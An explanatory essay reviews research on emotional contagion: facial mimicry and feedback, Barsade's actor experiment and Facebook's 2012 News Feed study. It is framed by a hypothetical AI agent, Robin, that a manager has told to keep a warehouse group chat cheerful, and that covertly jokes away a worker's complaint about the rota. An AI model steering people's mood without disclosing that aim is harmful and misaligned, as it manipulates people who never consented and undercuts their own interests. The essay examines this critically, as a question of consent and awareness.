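# Emotional contagion in human groups and the risk that AI agents steer collective mood unnoticed

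## What emotional contagion is and what it would mean to notice it

Emotional contagion occurs when one person expresses a mood or emotion and others exposed to it begin to feel it too. A gloomy colleague can make a whole office gloomier within an hour, and laughter can spread to people who never heard the joke. Psychologists have mostly studied emotional contagion among people who can see and hear each other, but the question now extends to people who meet only through text, and to software that writes some of that text or decides who sees it. A group can now catch a mood from a member that is an AI agent, meaning a program built on an AI model that acts by itself in a conversation or on a platform.

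Suppose seven coworkers at a warehouse share a group chat for swapping shifts. Their manager has added an AI agent, Robin, and told it to keep the mood up. One evening Dana writes that the rota has changed for the third time this month and that nobody asked her. Robin replies within seconds, thanking her warmly for covering last Saturday and joking about the rota changes. Two people post laughing faces. Dana writes "ha, fine", and the conversation moves on to who is bringing food on Friday. Most people in the chat would probably say Robin's reply made the evening better.

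### Emotion, mood and group affect

An emotion is usually short and about something, as when Dana is irritated at the rota. Hatfield, Bensman and colleagues (2014), in *New Perspectives on Emotional Contagion*, describe emotion as a package of conscious feeling, expression in face, voice and posture, changes in the nervous system, and behaviour, each of which can affect the others. A mood lasts longer and need not be about anything. If Dana is still short-tempered with everyone at breakfast, that is a mood. Affect is the general word for both. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling or message is, so irritation and sadness both have negative valence although they feel different.

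Group affect, or collective mood, is the shared or average feeling state of a group's members. A group can have an average mood that its members don't share. If three of seven people are elated, three are miserable and one feels middling, the average is the same as if all seven felt middling, but they have no common mood. Mood steering, which Robin's instruction requires, means choosing messages, or what people see, in order to move a group's affect towards a target.

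### Copying a face and feeling the copy

The psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson set out the best-known explanation of emotional contagion in the early 1990s. In their account, two people who are talking continuously copy bits of each other's facial expressions, voice and posture without meaning to. Copying an expression then affects how the copier feels. Moving one's own muscles into a faint smile, for example, contributes to a feeling of pleasure. The copier ends up feeling a weaker version of the emotion the other person is expressing. In their later review, Hatfield and colleagues call this process "relatively automatic, unintentional, uncontrollable, and largely inaccessible to conversant awareness". If that is right, people will rarely notice contagion while it happens.

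The evidence that people copy faces is good. The evidence that the copying produces the feeling is much less so. Hess and Blairy (2001), in *Facial mimicry and emotional contagion to dynamic emotional facial expressions*, attached electrodes to the faces of 41 women and showed them fifteen-second clips of people who were recalling or imagining something emotional. The women's muscles mirrored the happy, sad and angry clips, and the women also caught some happiness and sadness. But the statistical analysis found no sign that the copying explained the catching. (An equipment fault cost the researchers most of their recordings from the main smiling muscle, so for happiness they had to rely on the muscle around the eye.)

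Deng and Hu (2018), in *Matching Your Face or Appraising the Situation*, found the same gap. Their 30 students watched computer-made faces turn happy or angry, and reported feeling happier after the happy faces and angrier after the angry ones. Their smiling muscles responded to the happy faces, but their frowning muscles did not respond to the angry ones. Students whose smiling muscles moved more did not report feeling happier (the correlation was −0.03). A study of 30 people could easily miss a modest link, and Deng and Hu do not rule one out. One later experiment, *Mimicking and sharing emotions* (2020), found that copying accounts for part of the caught feeling. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The shared neural substrates of emotional mimicry and emotional contagion*, mention that result among several negative ones. They also pooled 47 brain-imaging papers and found only partial overlap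 between the regions active in copying an expression and those active in catching an emotion.

The theory also depends on facial feedback, the claim that making an expression changes what one feels. In its most famous test, in 1988, Fritz Strack and two colleagues had people rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. Holding the pen between the teeth forces something like a smile, and holding it between the lips prevents one. *An Audience Facilitates Facial Feedback* explains that the participants thought they were imitating people with impairments who write with their mouths, a story meant to keep them from thinking of the pose as a smile. The teeth group found the cartoons funnier, and for years this was the standard evidence that smiling without knowing it can change how a person feels. Then 17 laboratories repeated the experiment with 1,894 participants, and *Kinds of Replication*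 reports that the average difference in ratings was 0.03.

Defenders of the original study answered that the laboratories had filmed their participants, and that people monitor themselves when they know they are on camera. *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis* (Coles, March and colleagues, 2022) counters with a meta-analysis of 286 effects from 137 studies, which found a small and very variable effect whether or not participants were filmed.

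How small is small? Researchers usually answer with an effect size called Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of individuals, which expresses how widely people differ from one another. Say one group rates its happiness at 4.5 on a seven-point scale and another at 4.2, with a standard deviation of 1.5. Then

d = (4.5 − 4.2) / 1.5 = 0.2,

which is also about the average that the meta-analysis found for facial feedback. The two groups overlap almost completely. Pick one person at random from each, and the one from the happier group will be the happier of the two about 56 times in 100, where a coin toss would give 50. Someone whose mood swings by a point or more in an ordinary day has little hope of picking out a shift of 0.3 by introspection. An experimenter who compares 400 people in each group will detect it about four times in five.

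Coles and colleagues then ran their own test, which believers and sceptics designed together. The 3,878 participants, in 19 countries, took part online and thought the study was about movement and mental arithmetic. For five seconds at a time, some copied a photograph of a smiling actor, some moved particular face muscles on instruction, and some held the pen. Compared with a neutral pose, copying the photograph raised happiness by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and moving the muscles raised it by 0.40. Relative to the variation among participants, both effects come to a d of roughly 0.3. Holding the pen raised happiness by 0.04 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These figures rest on 1,504 people, because the team excluded anyone who showed any awareness of the hypothesis, 46 per cent of the sample. Under looser rules the pen's effect grew to 0.14 and became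 statistically significant, but the team had said in advance that it would treat such an analysis as weaker evidence.

So facial feedback seems to be real, small, and clearest in people who know they are making a face. This is a problem for a theory in which people copy expressions without awareness, since the covert pen task is closer to that situation than a deliberate smile is. It does not refute the theory, because biting on a pen uses muscles that a smile does not, and participants said the result felt much less like a genuine expression of happiness. The newest pen experiments, in *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces*, had mixed results. The smiling posture made happy faces look more positive but did not change how neutral and angry faces looked. Söderkvist, Ohlén and Dimberg (2017), in *How the Experience of Emotion is Modulated by Facial Feedback*, found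 that pictures seemed more pleasant during a smile than during a frown, but the difference was gone five minutes later, so a lasting group mood would need repeated exposure or some other mechanism.

### Taking a cue from other people's reactions

Social appraisal is one such mechanism, in which people judge an event partly by how others react to it. People who come to share a judgement then feel similarly about the event. The two laughing faces in the warehouse chat suggested to everyone else that the row about the rota was nothing serious.

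Deng and Hu tested this in a second experiment with 38 students. A face on a screen glanced either towards a blurred picture of two people or away from it, and then turned angry or happy. The direction of the glance affected the anger the students caught but not the happiness. That makes sense if a smile is pleasant by itself, while an angry face makes people wonder what it is angry about.

People may rely more on others' reactions when they have little other information. In *Kick Cat Effect*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 31 students happy, sad and neutral faces, sometimes on their own and sometimes after a picture of an everyday scene such as a bus stop. Contagion was stronger without the scene, by about a quarter of a point on a nine-point scale. The researchers interpret this as people using social appraisal to fill a gap in information, but they acknowledge that a scene may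 simply draw attention away from the face. The faces without scenes also always came first, so the students may have tired of faces by the time they saw the others. If the gap-filling explanation is right, it should also apply to group chats, where people can't see each other's surroundings, though the study did not test chats.

Overall, experiments on small samples of students support social appraisal fairly well. It also fits the argument in *Broadening the Perspective on Emotional Contagion and Emotional Mimicry* that emotions, unlike diseases, spread selectively, under the control of social factors. Hess and Blairy mention earlier work in which viewers were more likely to copy a politician's expressions if they shared his beliefs. The emotions people catch may therefore depend on who they think the source is, which matters when the source is a program with a human first name.

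*Intragroup emotion convergence* (2019) adds that, besides copying and appraisal, shared activity makes people's feelings more alike. People engaged in a common task attend to the same events and move in sync, most obviously when they sing, dance or march.

### What can pass through text

Emotional words can also affect a reader directly. Reading "I'm so fed up" may call up a memory or image of being fed up, and with it some of the feeling. Hatfield and colleagues include mental simulation and imagery among the causes of contagion, along with seeing a face. They also describe an experiment that suggests words transmit emotion only weakly. People's judgements of what another person felt followed what that person claimed to feel, but their own emotions followed the person's non-verbal signals more closely. Dana might therefore read that Robin is delighted and believe it, but not feel delighted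 herself.

Still, members of virtual teams have detected and caught one another's emotions through instant messages alone, according to work cited in *Don't you tweet me badly* (Gruda, Ojo and Psychogios, 2022). The paper's own study is larger but less conclusive. It used an algorithm to score anxiety in the tweets of 197 senior executives and 958 employees of the same 79 organisations over 316 days. Anxious tweets from executives predicted anxious tweets from employees, more strongly once the COVID-19 pandemic had begun. But the executives and employees lived through the same events, which could explain the link, and more Twitter data alone would not remove this confounding. The algorithm also scored words, which may not match what the writers felt. Experiments avoid the confounding, including one in which Facebook changed how many emotional posts people saw in their News Feeds.

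Of the mechanisms described so far, mimicry with bodily feedback depends most on a face or a voice. Olszanowski and Wróbel (2024), in *Why we mimic emotions even when no one is watching*, observe that research on emotional mimicry has focused on responses to faces, and that its rules may not apply where people cannot see each other. The mechanisms left in a text chat are social appraisal and emotional words. Both require the reader to take in a message, so the expression is visible. Everyone in the warehouse chat read Robin's joke, but its effect and the reason for it can stay hidden.

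### Near neighbours of contagion

*How do emotionally intelligent individuals react to other people's emotions* defines empathy broadly as the capacity to imagine, experience and understand what another person is feeling. Contagion requires no understanding, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Emotions spread like contagious diseases*, stress that the person who catches an emotion need not even be aware of the other person's. Ines, who read Dana's complaint on the bus, may feel flat all evening without thinking about Dana again.

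A shared cause can look like contagion from outside. If the rota change annoyed all seven people separately, seven irritated messages would appear in the chat even though no one's mood had spread to anyone else. Researchers can tell the two apart by changing one person's expression and keeping everything else the same, as Sigal Barsade did when she placed an actor in groups that were dividing up a bonus.

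People also match each other's tone without feeling it. Dana's "ha, fine" may be good manners. Liu and colleagues class contagious yawning as imitation, because copied behaviour alone does not prove that an emotion has spread. Any study that infers mood from messages faces this problem. Software that scored the warehouse chat would record a successful evening even if Dana were still furious.

### Four things to notice

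To ask whether people could have noticed an influence on their mood is to ask about four separate things.

1. That one's mood changed. Dana was irritated at eight o'clock and cheerful at nine, and may or may not have remarked on it.
2. Who or what changed it. She might credit Robin's joke, or the two laughing colleagues, or her dinner.
3. That the source is a machine. Robin has an ordinary name and writes like anyone else.
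4. That changing mood was its purpose. The manager's instruction does not appear in the chat.

A person can easily have one of these and miss the rest. Ines knows that Robin is an AI agent, because the manager mentioned it when she joined, but she thinks its job is to find people for shift swaps. Tom has noticed that Robin jokes whenever somebody complains, but he thinks Robin is a relentlessly cheerful man at the other site. Dana knows she feels better and thanks her two colleagues for it. She is partly right, because their laughter improved her mood, but Robin made them laugh. When a mood spreads between people, those who pass it on may be as unaware of its source as those who receive it.

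Disclosure can mean telling people that an AI is present or telling them that it is trying to influence them. A label reading "AI" next to Robin's name would have helped Tom, but Ines already knew that Robin was an AI. A notice that Robin tries to keep spirits up would have helped both. Dana could not have learned from either one whether her own mood had changed that evening, and if it had changed only as much as laboratory studies usually find, she could hardly have felt the difference.

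Psychological experiments mostly check only whether participants have guessed the study's purpose. The people whom Coles and colleagues kept in their main analysis had not guessed that the researchers expected moving their faces to change how happy they felt, but they knew they were moving their faces and could report their happiness. The women in Hess and Blairy's experiment reported their mood on a form that also asked about bodily sensations such as butterflies in the stomach. In earlier studies, people had typically taken this form for a measure of stress. "Unaware" in this literature therefore tends to mean that people had not worked out what the study was for, whether or not they had felt a change.

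### Welcome influence and consent

Robin's joke did no obvious harm. Dana had a better evening, and if asked the next day, she might have said she was glad of it. People cheer each other up all the time without permission, and requiring permission would be absurd.

The question of consent still arises, because an influence can be good for someone who had no say in it. Being glad of it afterwards is also different from agreeing to it beforehand, and a person who never learns of the influence can do neither. When a friend jokes Dana out of a temper, she can see what the friend is doing, understand roughly why, and say she would rather stay angry. She can do none of this with Robin, whose aim comes from a manager who is not in the conversation and has an interest in quiet about the rota. Her irritation was also useful to her because it gave her a reason to press for a fixed schedule, but that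 subject had gone by the time the talk turned to food. Perhaps she would have dropped it anyway. But the manager didn't ask workers about Robin, and one who wanted a pleasant chat would have answered differently from one who wanted the rota fixed.

Researchers have established ways of asking people for permission to study them. Informed consent is agreement that a person gives freely after learning what the researchers will do, why, and how to refuse. Agreement isn't informed consent if the person lacks that information or can't refuse without serious consequences. Debriefing means telling participants after a study what the researchers did to them and why. It repairs some of the harm done by a cover story and lets people object, but only after the study has been done to them.

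Emotion researchers often don't reveal a study's purpose until the end, since people who know the hypothesis behave differently. The women who took part in Hess and Blairy's study signed a form that described the electrodes on their faces as skin temperature sensors. They knew that a camera would film them, but not where it was. Afterwards the experimenter asked what they thought the study had been about, then explained it fully and answered their questions. It is debatable whether their consent was properly informed, but they knew they were in an experiment, which nobody in the warehouse chat has any reason to suspect.

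## An actor who changed the mood of salary committees

The students on Sigal Barsade's salary committees knew they were being filmed for an experiment, but they didn't know that one member of each committee was a confederate, someone working for the experimenter while posing as a participant. He was a drama student whom Barsade had trained to act out a mood. Barsade published the experiment in a journal in 2002. *The Ripple Effect*, an earlier working paper (Barsade, 2001), also describes a second study and some questions about awareness that she left out of the journal version.

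Ninety-four business undergraduates took part in 29 groups, each made up of two to four students and the actor. Each student played a department head with one employee being considered for a bonus. The students had to get as much as they could for their own employee, but also spend a limited fund in the way that best served the company. If they failed to agree in time, nobody would get anything. They had seven minutes to read the papers and thirty to present their cases and negotiate an agreement.

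The same actor joined all 29 groups and played one of four randomly assigned moods in each. He smiled often in the two pleasant moods and never in the two unpleasant ones. To show high energy he sat up straight, spoke fast and looked people in the eye, and to show low energy he slouched, spoke slowly and looked away. In every group he gave an identical speech for his candidate, suggested the same sum if anyone asked, and made concessions in fixed steps. He had to improvise the rest, so he may have been more useful to the group in some moods than in others. Barsade had students and outside observers rate his contribution to the task, and those ratings did not explain the results. The mood must have spread mostly through his face, voice and posture, which a text chat does not convey.

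### How far the mood moved

Before the exercise, students rated how well ten adjectives such as "happy" and "gloomy" described them at that moment, on a scale from 1 to 9. Afterwards they rated how they had felt during the second half, when most of the negotiating took place. Four coders also watched recordings that showed the students but not the actor, and rated each student's pleasant mood every two minutes on a scale from 1 to 5. The coders didn't know the purpose of the study or which mood the actor was playing.

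| Mood the actor played | Change in students' own ratings | Coders' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Serene warmth (pleasant, low energy) | +0.66 | 2.76 |
| Cheerful enthusiasm (pleasant, high energy) | +0.16 | 2.75 |
| Depressed sluggishness (unpleasant, low energy) | −0.07 | 2.25 |
| Hostile irritability (unpleasant, high energy) | −0.44 | 2.41 |

Overall, students who sat with a pleasant actor reported a rise of 0.41 points, and those who sat with an unpleasant one reported a fall of 0.26. The coders gave the first set an average of 2.75 and the second 2.33. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation among students gives approximate effect sizes:

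self-report: d = (0.41 − (−0.26)) / 1.07 = 0.67 / 1.07 ≈ 0.63

coders: d = (2.75 − 2.33) / 0.50 = 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84

These effects are two to four times as large as those of posing a facial expression oneself. If one student were picked at random from each condition, the one who sat with the pleasant actor would report the more positive change in mood about 67% of the time.

The estimates are imprecise because students in the same group affect one another, so 29 groups provide less information than 94 separate people would. Barsade's analysis accounts for this. Her test statistic for the self-reports implies a margin of error of about 0.4 either way, so the true d could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.0. She also ran no groups with a neutral actor, so the figure of 0.63 compares a good-humoured colleague with a bad-tempered one. The effect of either compared with an ordinary colleague is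 presumably smaller.

### Two predictions that failed

Barsade had expected unpleasant moods to spread more than pleasant ones, because people pay more attention to bad things than to good ones and because Bartel and Saavedra, who studied 70 working groups, had found that the groups converged more readily on unpleasant moods. In her own experiment, the rise in mood with a pleasant actor and the fall with an unpleasant one did not differ significantly in size, and neither did the trends in the coders' ratings. The experiment therefore doesn't show that bad moods are more contagious, but it is also weak evidence that the two are equally contagious. With about 46 students with each kind of actor and no neutral actor for comparison, Barsade could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction.

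She also expected energetic moods to spread more than quiet ones, but the coders saw no difference. In the self-reports, students felt better with a low-energy actor than with a high-energy one, whether he acted pleasant or unpleasant, with an average change of +0.30 against −0.14. (The journal article prints the second figure without its minus sign, but the two high-energy moods in the table average −0.14.) Barsade suggests in the working paper that a very eager rival may have seemed overzealous in a contest for money. She cites an experiment by Lanzetta and Englis in which people who expected to cooperate with someone answered smiles with smiles, while those who expected to compete answered with grimaces.

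*Emotional Contagion*, Pattillo's magazine guide to the subject, overstates the result when it reports that every emotion the actor expressed was contagious. Students who sat with the sluggish actor reported hardly any change in their mood, although the coders gave them the lowest ratings.

### Cooperation, conflict and money

The coders rated groups in a better mood as more cooperative (a correlation of 0.44) and as having less conflict (−0.42). Happier groups also split the money more evenly. *Emotional Contagion in Code* (2025), a study of emoji reactions among software developers, cites Barsade as showing that positive contagion "leads to" improved cooperation and less conflict, and she puts it in much the same way.

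The evidence that the students' mood caused their groups' behavior is poor. Barsade assigned the actor's mood at random, but predicted group behavior from the students' mood, which was not randomly assigned. A group that got on well for some other reason would have been both happier and more cooperative. The same coders also rated both mood and behavior, and a cheerful group may simply look cooperative. This problem is less serious for conflict, because the students' own reports of their mood also correlated with the coders' ratings of conflict, at −0.48.

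A cleaner test would compare students according to the actor's mood. The journal article's table of correlations allows this for individual cooperativeness, and the effect almost disappears. Group members rated students who had sat with a pleasant actor no more cooperative than other students (a correlation of −0.06), and those students rated themselves only slightly more cooperative (0.09). The published tests for conflict and for the division of the money use only the group's mood. The actor clearly changed how students felt, but it is unclear whether he changed what their committees did. Pattillo also lists better performance among the benefits of a good mood, but Barsade measured only how well the students thought they and their colleagues had done.

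### What the students noticed

After the exercise, Barsade asked the students what they thought the experiment was for. Most wrote about group dynamics or negotiation, such as whether women and men negotiate differently. One student suspected that someone in the room was working for the experimenter, though she didn't know why, and Barsade removed her data.

The students did notice the actor's mood. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated his pleasantness at 6.59 when he played a pleasant mood and 3.89 when he played an unpleasant one. They also rated the whole group's mood about one point higher on a 7-point scale when he acted pleasant. They did not realize that he was faking his mood, or that he was doing it to change how they felt. People working with an AI teammate that has an ordinary human name could likewise notice the mood it expresses without realizing that it is faked to influence them.

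In the journal article, Barsade leaves it to future research to establish whether the students knew that their mood had changed and that the actor had changed it. The working paper gets a little closer by reporting what students said had influenced their mood and effectiveness. They connected how pleasantly they had behaved with their own personalities and the way other members acted. They did not connect their mood with their effectiveness, which they attributed to their intellectual abilities and the amount of money they had won. They evidently had some idea that other people affected them, but that falls well short of identifying the actor as the source.

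Later retellings make the students sound more oblivious. Marina Krakovsky, in Wharton Magazine, writes that none of them seemed aware of what had happened (she also gives the number of groups as four, not 29). Barsade (2014), in *Faster than a Speeding Text*, says they had "no inkling" that the actor's displayed emotion had directed their behaviour and decisions. But the correlations don't establish that he influenced their decisions, and if he didn't, the students were right not to credit him. A student could also attribute her success to negotiating skill and still have noticed that he irritated her.

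The participants had agreed to a filmed group exercise, but not to being cheered up or annoyed. Barsade told them what she had done only after everyone had finished, when she debriefed them in class and in writing. They took part to meet a requirement of a compulsory course, which may have made it awkward to refuse.

### Whether people know they have caught a mood

Barsade later told Pattillo that "study after study" had found that people generally do not realise contagion is happening. Direct evidence is harder to find than this suggests, partly because researchers often define contagion as unconscious. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, for example, describes it as "largely automatic and unconscious" transmission. Barsade, Ramarajan and Westen (2009) are more careful in *Implicit affect in organizations*, where they write about emotional processes that run outside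 awareness but can still influence what a person consciously feels.

The standard questionnaire on contagion cannot settle the matter, because it asks people how strongly other people's emotions affect them. *Facial Reactivity to Emotional Stimuli is Related to Empathic Concern* points out that this assumes people are aware of their own reactions, and there is some reason to doubt that they are. *Relationship of Susceptibility to Emotional Contagion with Automatic Emotion Processing* compared the questionnaire answers of 104 people with how much an emotional face automatically influenced their response to a neutral face that followed it. For happy faces the correlation was −0.11, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The happy faces influenced the 28 people who had noticed them about as much as they influenced everyone else. Still, seeing a face on a screen is very different from spending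 half an hour with a bad-tempered colleague, and the questionnaire and the test may measure different things.

The most direct evidence on whether people notice being influenced concerns preferences rather than moods. In *Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults*, people chose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, and another person's choices influenced theirs. Of the 74 who were asked whether they had noticed their own behaviour changing, 57 per cent said they had. Those who noticed shifted about as much as those who did not. This is weak evidence that noticing makes no difference, because the data favoured that conclusion over the alternative by less than two to one.

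If moods work the same way, noticing contagion would do little to stop it. Barsade is more hopeful, and told Pattillo that understanding contagion is "a form of inoculation". She recommends finding the source of a bad mood and either addressing it openly or looking away. That may work for people who act on it, but in her own working paper, students who habitually pay close attention to the people around them caught more of the mood. Attentive people take in more of other people's expressions, but it isn't clear that they also recognize how those expressions affect them.

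### Working teams and their leaders

Thirty minutes with strangers is a poor model of a job, but Barsade also cites field studies of real teams. In these, Totterdell and colleagues found that the moods of nurses, accountants and professional cricketers were related to those of their teammates, even after allowing for shared problems at work or the state of the match. But the researchers measured everyone's mood at the same time, which makes it hard to say who influenced whom.

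Barsade's second study has a similar weakness. She gave the same bonus exercise to 113 MBA students in 26 groups, without an actor. At the start, group membership explained none of the variation in their moods, as expected with random assignment. By the second half it explained 24 per cent. Contagion could have caused this, but so could the negotiation itself, since everyone in a group experienced the same quarrel or the same fair deal. Groups whose members were closer friends converged more, which fits either explanation.

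The students in the salary committees might each have reacted to the actor separately, without passing the mood on to one another. Dezecache, Conty and colleagues (2013) tested more directly whether emotion can pass through one person to another in *Evidence for Unintentional Emotional Contagion Beyond Dyads*. One person watched somebody expressing joy or fear, and a third person saw only the watcher's face. The third person's facial muscles and skin still responded to the emotion, even when the watcher's face showed too little for people to recognise it. The watcher did not know that anyone was looking. A student in a committee might therefore catch the actor's mood from a neighbour who was unaware of showing it.

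The actor had no authority over anyone, and students rated him as no more of a leader than the other members. A manager's mood might spread further. Pattillo writes that the most contagious people are often those in power, because others pay them the most attention. But when Hsee and colleagues tested this in 1990, people in the powerful role caught more emotion from their subordinates than their subordinates caught from them. The powerful role was a teacher, and people expect teachers to care how students feel, so the result may not extend to managers. People can also respond to a leader's emotion with a different one. *Classic and Recent Research on Facial Mimicry and Contagion* (2014) argues that someone who faces a powerful and angry opponent catches the anger only for a moment before fear replaces it. George found that leaders in good moods tend to have employees who perform better,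 but a team's good performance can also improve its leader's mood.

Companies already try to spread good moods, although these questions remain unsettled. Barsade advises managers to lift their own spirits before they meet their teams, and to make eye contact so that a good mood spreads faster. The sales company Amway urges its sellers to stay positive and pass it on, which it calls "positive programming", so the sellers at least know the company's aim. But if a manager follows Barsade's advice without telling the team, the team sees only a cheerful manager, and nobody debriefs them afterwards.

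## The Facebook News Feed experiment

A company that decides which posts people see can reach many millions of them at once. In January 2012, Facebook tested whether its choice of posts affected how emotionally people wrote. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, designed the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University. They published it in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. It caused an uproar because Facebook had not asked users for permission, which drew attention away from how little the experiment found and how hard the finding is to interpret.

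### Hiding emotional posts

The News Feed is the list of friends' posts that people see when they open Facebook. Friends usually write more than anyone can read, so a ranking algorithm selects which posts to show. From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook changed that selection for 689,003 people who used the site in English.

A program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC) sorted the posts, without any researcher reading them. The program contains lists of words that usually express particular emotions. A post counted as positive if it contained at least one word from the positive list, and as negative if it contained at least one from the negative list. By this rule, 46.8 per cent of posts were positive and 22.4 per cent were negative.

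Kramer and colleagues ran two experiments side by side. One hid some of the positive posts by people's friends, and the other hid some of the negative ones. Each time a person loaded the feed, every post of the chosen kind had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out, depending on the person's user ID. A hidden post might appear the next time the person looked, and it stayed on the friend's own page throughout. The paper doesn't give the average chance, but if the chances were spread evenly across that range, the typical person missed half of the posts of that kind at each viewing.

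Hiding posts changes a feed in other ways too, such as by moving older posts up. Each experiment therefore had its own control group, for whom Facebook hid a matching share of posts at random. Positive posts made up 46.8 per cent of all posts, so when someone in the experimental group lost 10 per cent of positive posts, someone in the control group lost 4.68 per cent of all posts. In the experiment on negative posts, the matching figure for the control group was 2.24 per cent.

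The researchers then measured the percentages of positive and negative words in each person's own status updates that week. They could do this only for people who posted something, which left about 155,000 in each of the four groups. The groups had not differed in the week before.

### One word in a thousand

| Posts hidden | Words counted | Change, in percentage points | t | Printed d | Weeks of posting per word |
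|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.10 | −5.63 (p < 0.001) | 0.02 | 5 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 2.71 (p = 0.007) | 0.001 | 13 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | −5.51 (p < 0.001) | 0.02 | 7 |
| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 2.19 (p < 0.003) | 0.008 | 8 |

The t statistic is the size of a difference relative to its uncertainty, and researchers usually treat a value above about 2 or below about -2 as statistically significant. All four changes meet that threshold and go in the direction expected if emotions are contagious. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive words and more negative ones, and people who saw fewer negative posts did the opposite.

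The last column converts the changes into everyday terms. The users posted 122 million words, or about 197 each for the week. A drop of 0.10 percentage points is one positive word fewer per thousand, and an average user takes about five weeks to write a thousand words. Each user therefore wrote, on average, about a fifth of a positive word less during the experiment. Pew Research Center's *Facebook’s experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014) observes that it is slightly over a thousand words long, so the effect amounts to changing one word in it.

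*In defense of Facebook* (Yarkoni, 2014) compares the largest effects, a d of 0.02, to a treatment that made American men a twentieth of an inch taller. If one person were picked at random from the group that saw fewer positive posts and one from the control group, the person from the control group would have the higher percentage of positive words about 50.6 times in 100.

Gelman (2014), a statistician, remarked that such a huge sample is useful for estimating tiny effects and perhaps also for getting a paper into a top journal. But an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02 standard deviations requires about 39,000 people per group, and an effect of 0.01 requires about 157,000. Facebook's groups were about the right size for the very small effects it found.

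### People also wrote less

Users who saw fewer emotional posts wrote less, which Kramer and colleagues call a withdrawal effect. Users wrote 96.7 per cent as many words as their control group when Facebook hid positive posts from their feeds, and 99.7 per cent as many when it hid negative posts. For the average user, the larger drop was six or seven words over the week, about thirty times the change in positive words.

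That result mattered to Facebook's business. The paper describes the experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. The New York Times' *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment* (2014) quotes Kramer explaining that the company worried that friends' happy posts might make people feel left out and that friends' negativity might drive people away from the site. People wrote slightly less when they saw fewer negative posts, so the experiment did not support the worry about negativity, at least as far as writing goes.

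The withdrawal effect is also why the researchers analysed percentages instead of counting emotional words. If people write less overall, the number of positive words falls even when their tone stays the same. Percentages correct for this, but they do not help if hiding posts discouraged some people from posting at all. The people left in the experimental groups would then differ slightly from those in the control groups, which could matter with effects this small.

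### Misprints in the statistics

Some of the printed figures do not agree with one another. When two groups are about the same size, Cohen's d is roughly 2t/√df, where df, the degrees of freedom, is almost the number of people compared. The paper gives df as 310,044 for the first experiment and 310,541 for the second, so the four effects should be

2 × 5.63 / √310,044 = 0.020

2 × 2.71 / √310,044 = 0.010

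2 × 5.51 / √310,541 = 0.020

2 × 2.19 / √310,541 = 0.008

Three of these match the paper. The second is ten times the printed 0.001, which is probably a misprint for 0.01. For the fourth result, the paper prints "P < 0.003", but with t = 2.19, the probability of a result at least that far from zero by chance is about 0.03.

The word totals look wrong as well. The paper reports that 1.8 million of 122 million words, or 1.6 per cent, were negative, but the correct percentage for those figures is 1.5. A total of 112 million would fit both this percentage and the one for positive words, and would mean that the average user posted 180 words instead of 197. The statistics for the withdrawal effect are harder to correct. The larger drop has the smaller test statistic (−4.78 against −7.22), while the difference between the two drops has a statistic of −77.9, so the three can't all come from comparable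 analyses.

In July 2014 the journal published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, in which its editor-in-chief, Verma, expressed concern about consent. The correction changed only the account of where Guillory had worked.

None of this overturns the main results, which have the two largest t statistics. But the paper's closing argument, that even a d of 0.001 matters at Facebook's scale, uses a figure that is probably a misprint. The fourth result is also weaker than it appears, because a p-value of 0.03 is unimpressive for one test out of four. The argument that users did more than copy their friends' tone depends on that result.

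### Whether the words show what people felt

The experiment relied on LIWC both to choose which posts to hide and to measure the outcome. The World Happiness Report (2022) describes the general method as simple word counting, where a higher percentage of words from an emotion's list is taken to mean that a text expresses more of that emotion. Word order makes no difference, so "I'm not happy about the rota" counts as positive because it contains "happy". Smithsonian Magazine's *Not Only Was Facebook's Massive Mood Manipulation Study Not Very Nice* reports a critic's complaint that the program also misses sarcasm and emojis. *Facebook's "Emotional Contagion" Study Design* adds that it misses slang, since a jazz musician who calls a solo "bad" is praising it.

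The program's mistakes, such as misreading sarcasm, probably did not create the result. Facebook assigned people to groups at random, so the program should have made these mistakes about equally often in each group, which would make a real difference look smaller. The mistakes matter much more for the claim that people's feelings changed, because that claim assumes that the percentage of emotional words people use rises and falls with their emotions, and the evidence for this is poor.

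Kramer and colleagues cite three studies for their claim that LIWC correlates with self-reported and physiological measures of well-being. Panger (2017), in *Emotion in Social Media*, checked the studies and found little support for the claim. In one, by Guillory herself, LIWC had not distinguished groups conveying negative emotion from groups conveying neutral emotion.

Panger then asked 344 Facebook users and 352 Twitter users to report their feelings several times a day for a week, and afterwards to rate the emotions in their own recent posts. Those ratings had a low to moderate correlation with how the users had felt. When Panger scored the same posts with LIWC, the correlation disappeared.

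In all four studies of young adults reported in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window*, Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019) found that how people said they felt during the day neither predicted nor was predicted by their use of emotion words on Facebook. Human judges who read the posts gauged these feelings consistently better than the word counts did. When the researchers simulated much larger samples, the word counts did correlate with feelings, but in three of six models the correlation was in the wrong direction, so a very large sample does not make up for a bad measure.

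Life satisfaction changes more slowly than mood, and word counts may measure it a little better. *Do Facebook Status Updates Reflect Subjective Well-Being* found that life satisfaction was related to negative expressions from the past nine or ten months, but not to positive ones.

A poor measure could also conceal a larger effect. In one study that Panger reviews, word counts either correlated with people's general emotional tendencies at 0.1 to 0.2 or did not correlate at all. Suppose the true correlation with mood is 0.1, and that hiding posts changed people's words only by changing their feelings. A shift of 0.02 in words would then mean a shift of 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2 in feelings, about the size of the average facial feedback effect. If people changed their words for some other reason, the shift in feelings could be zero.

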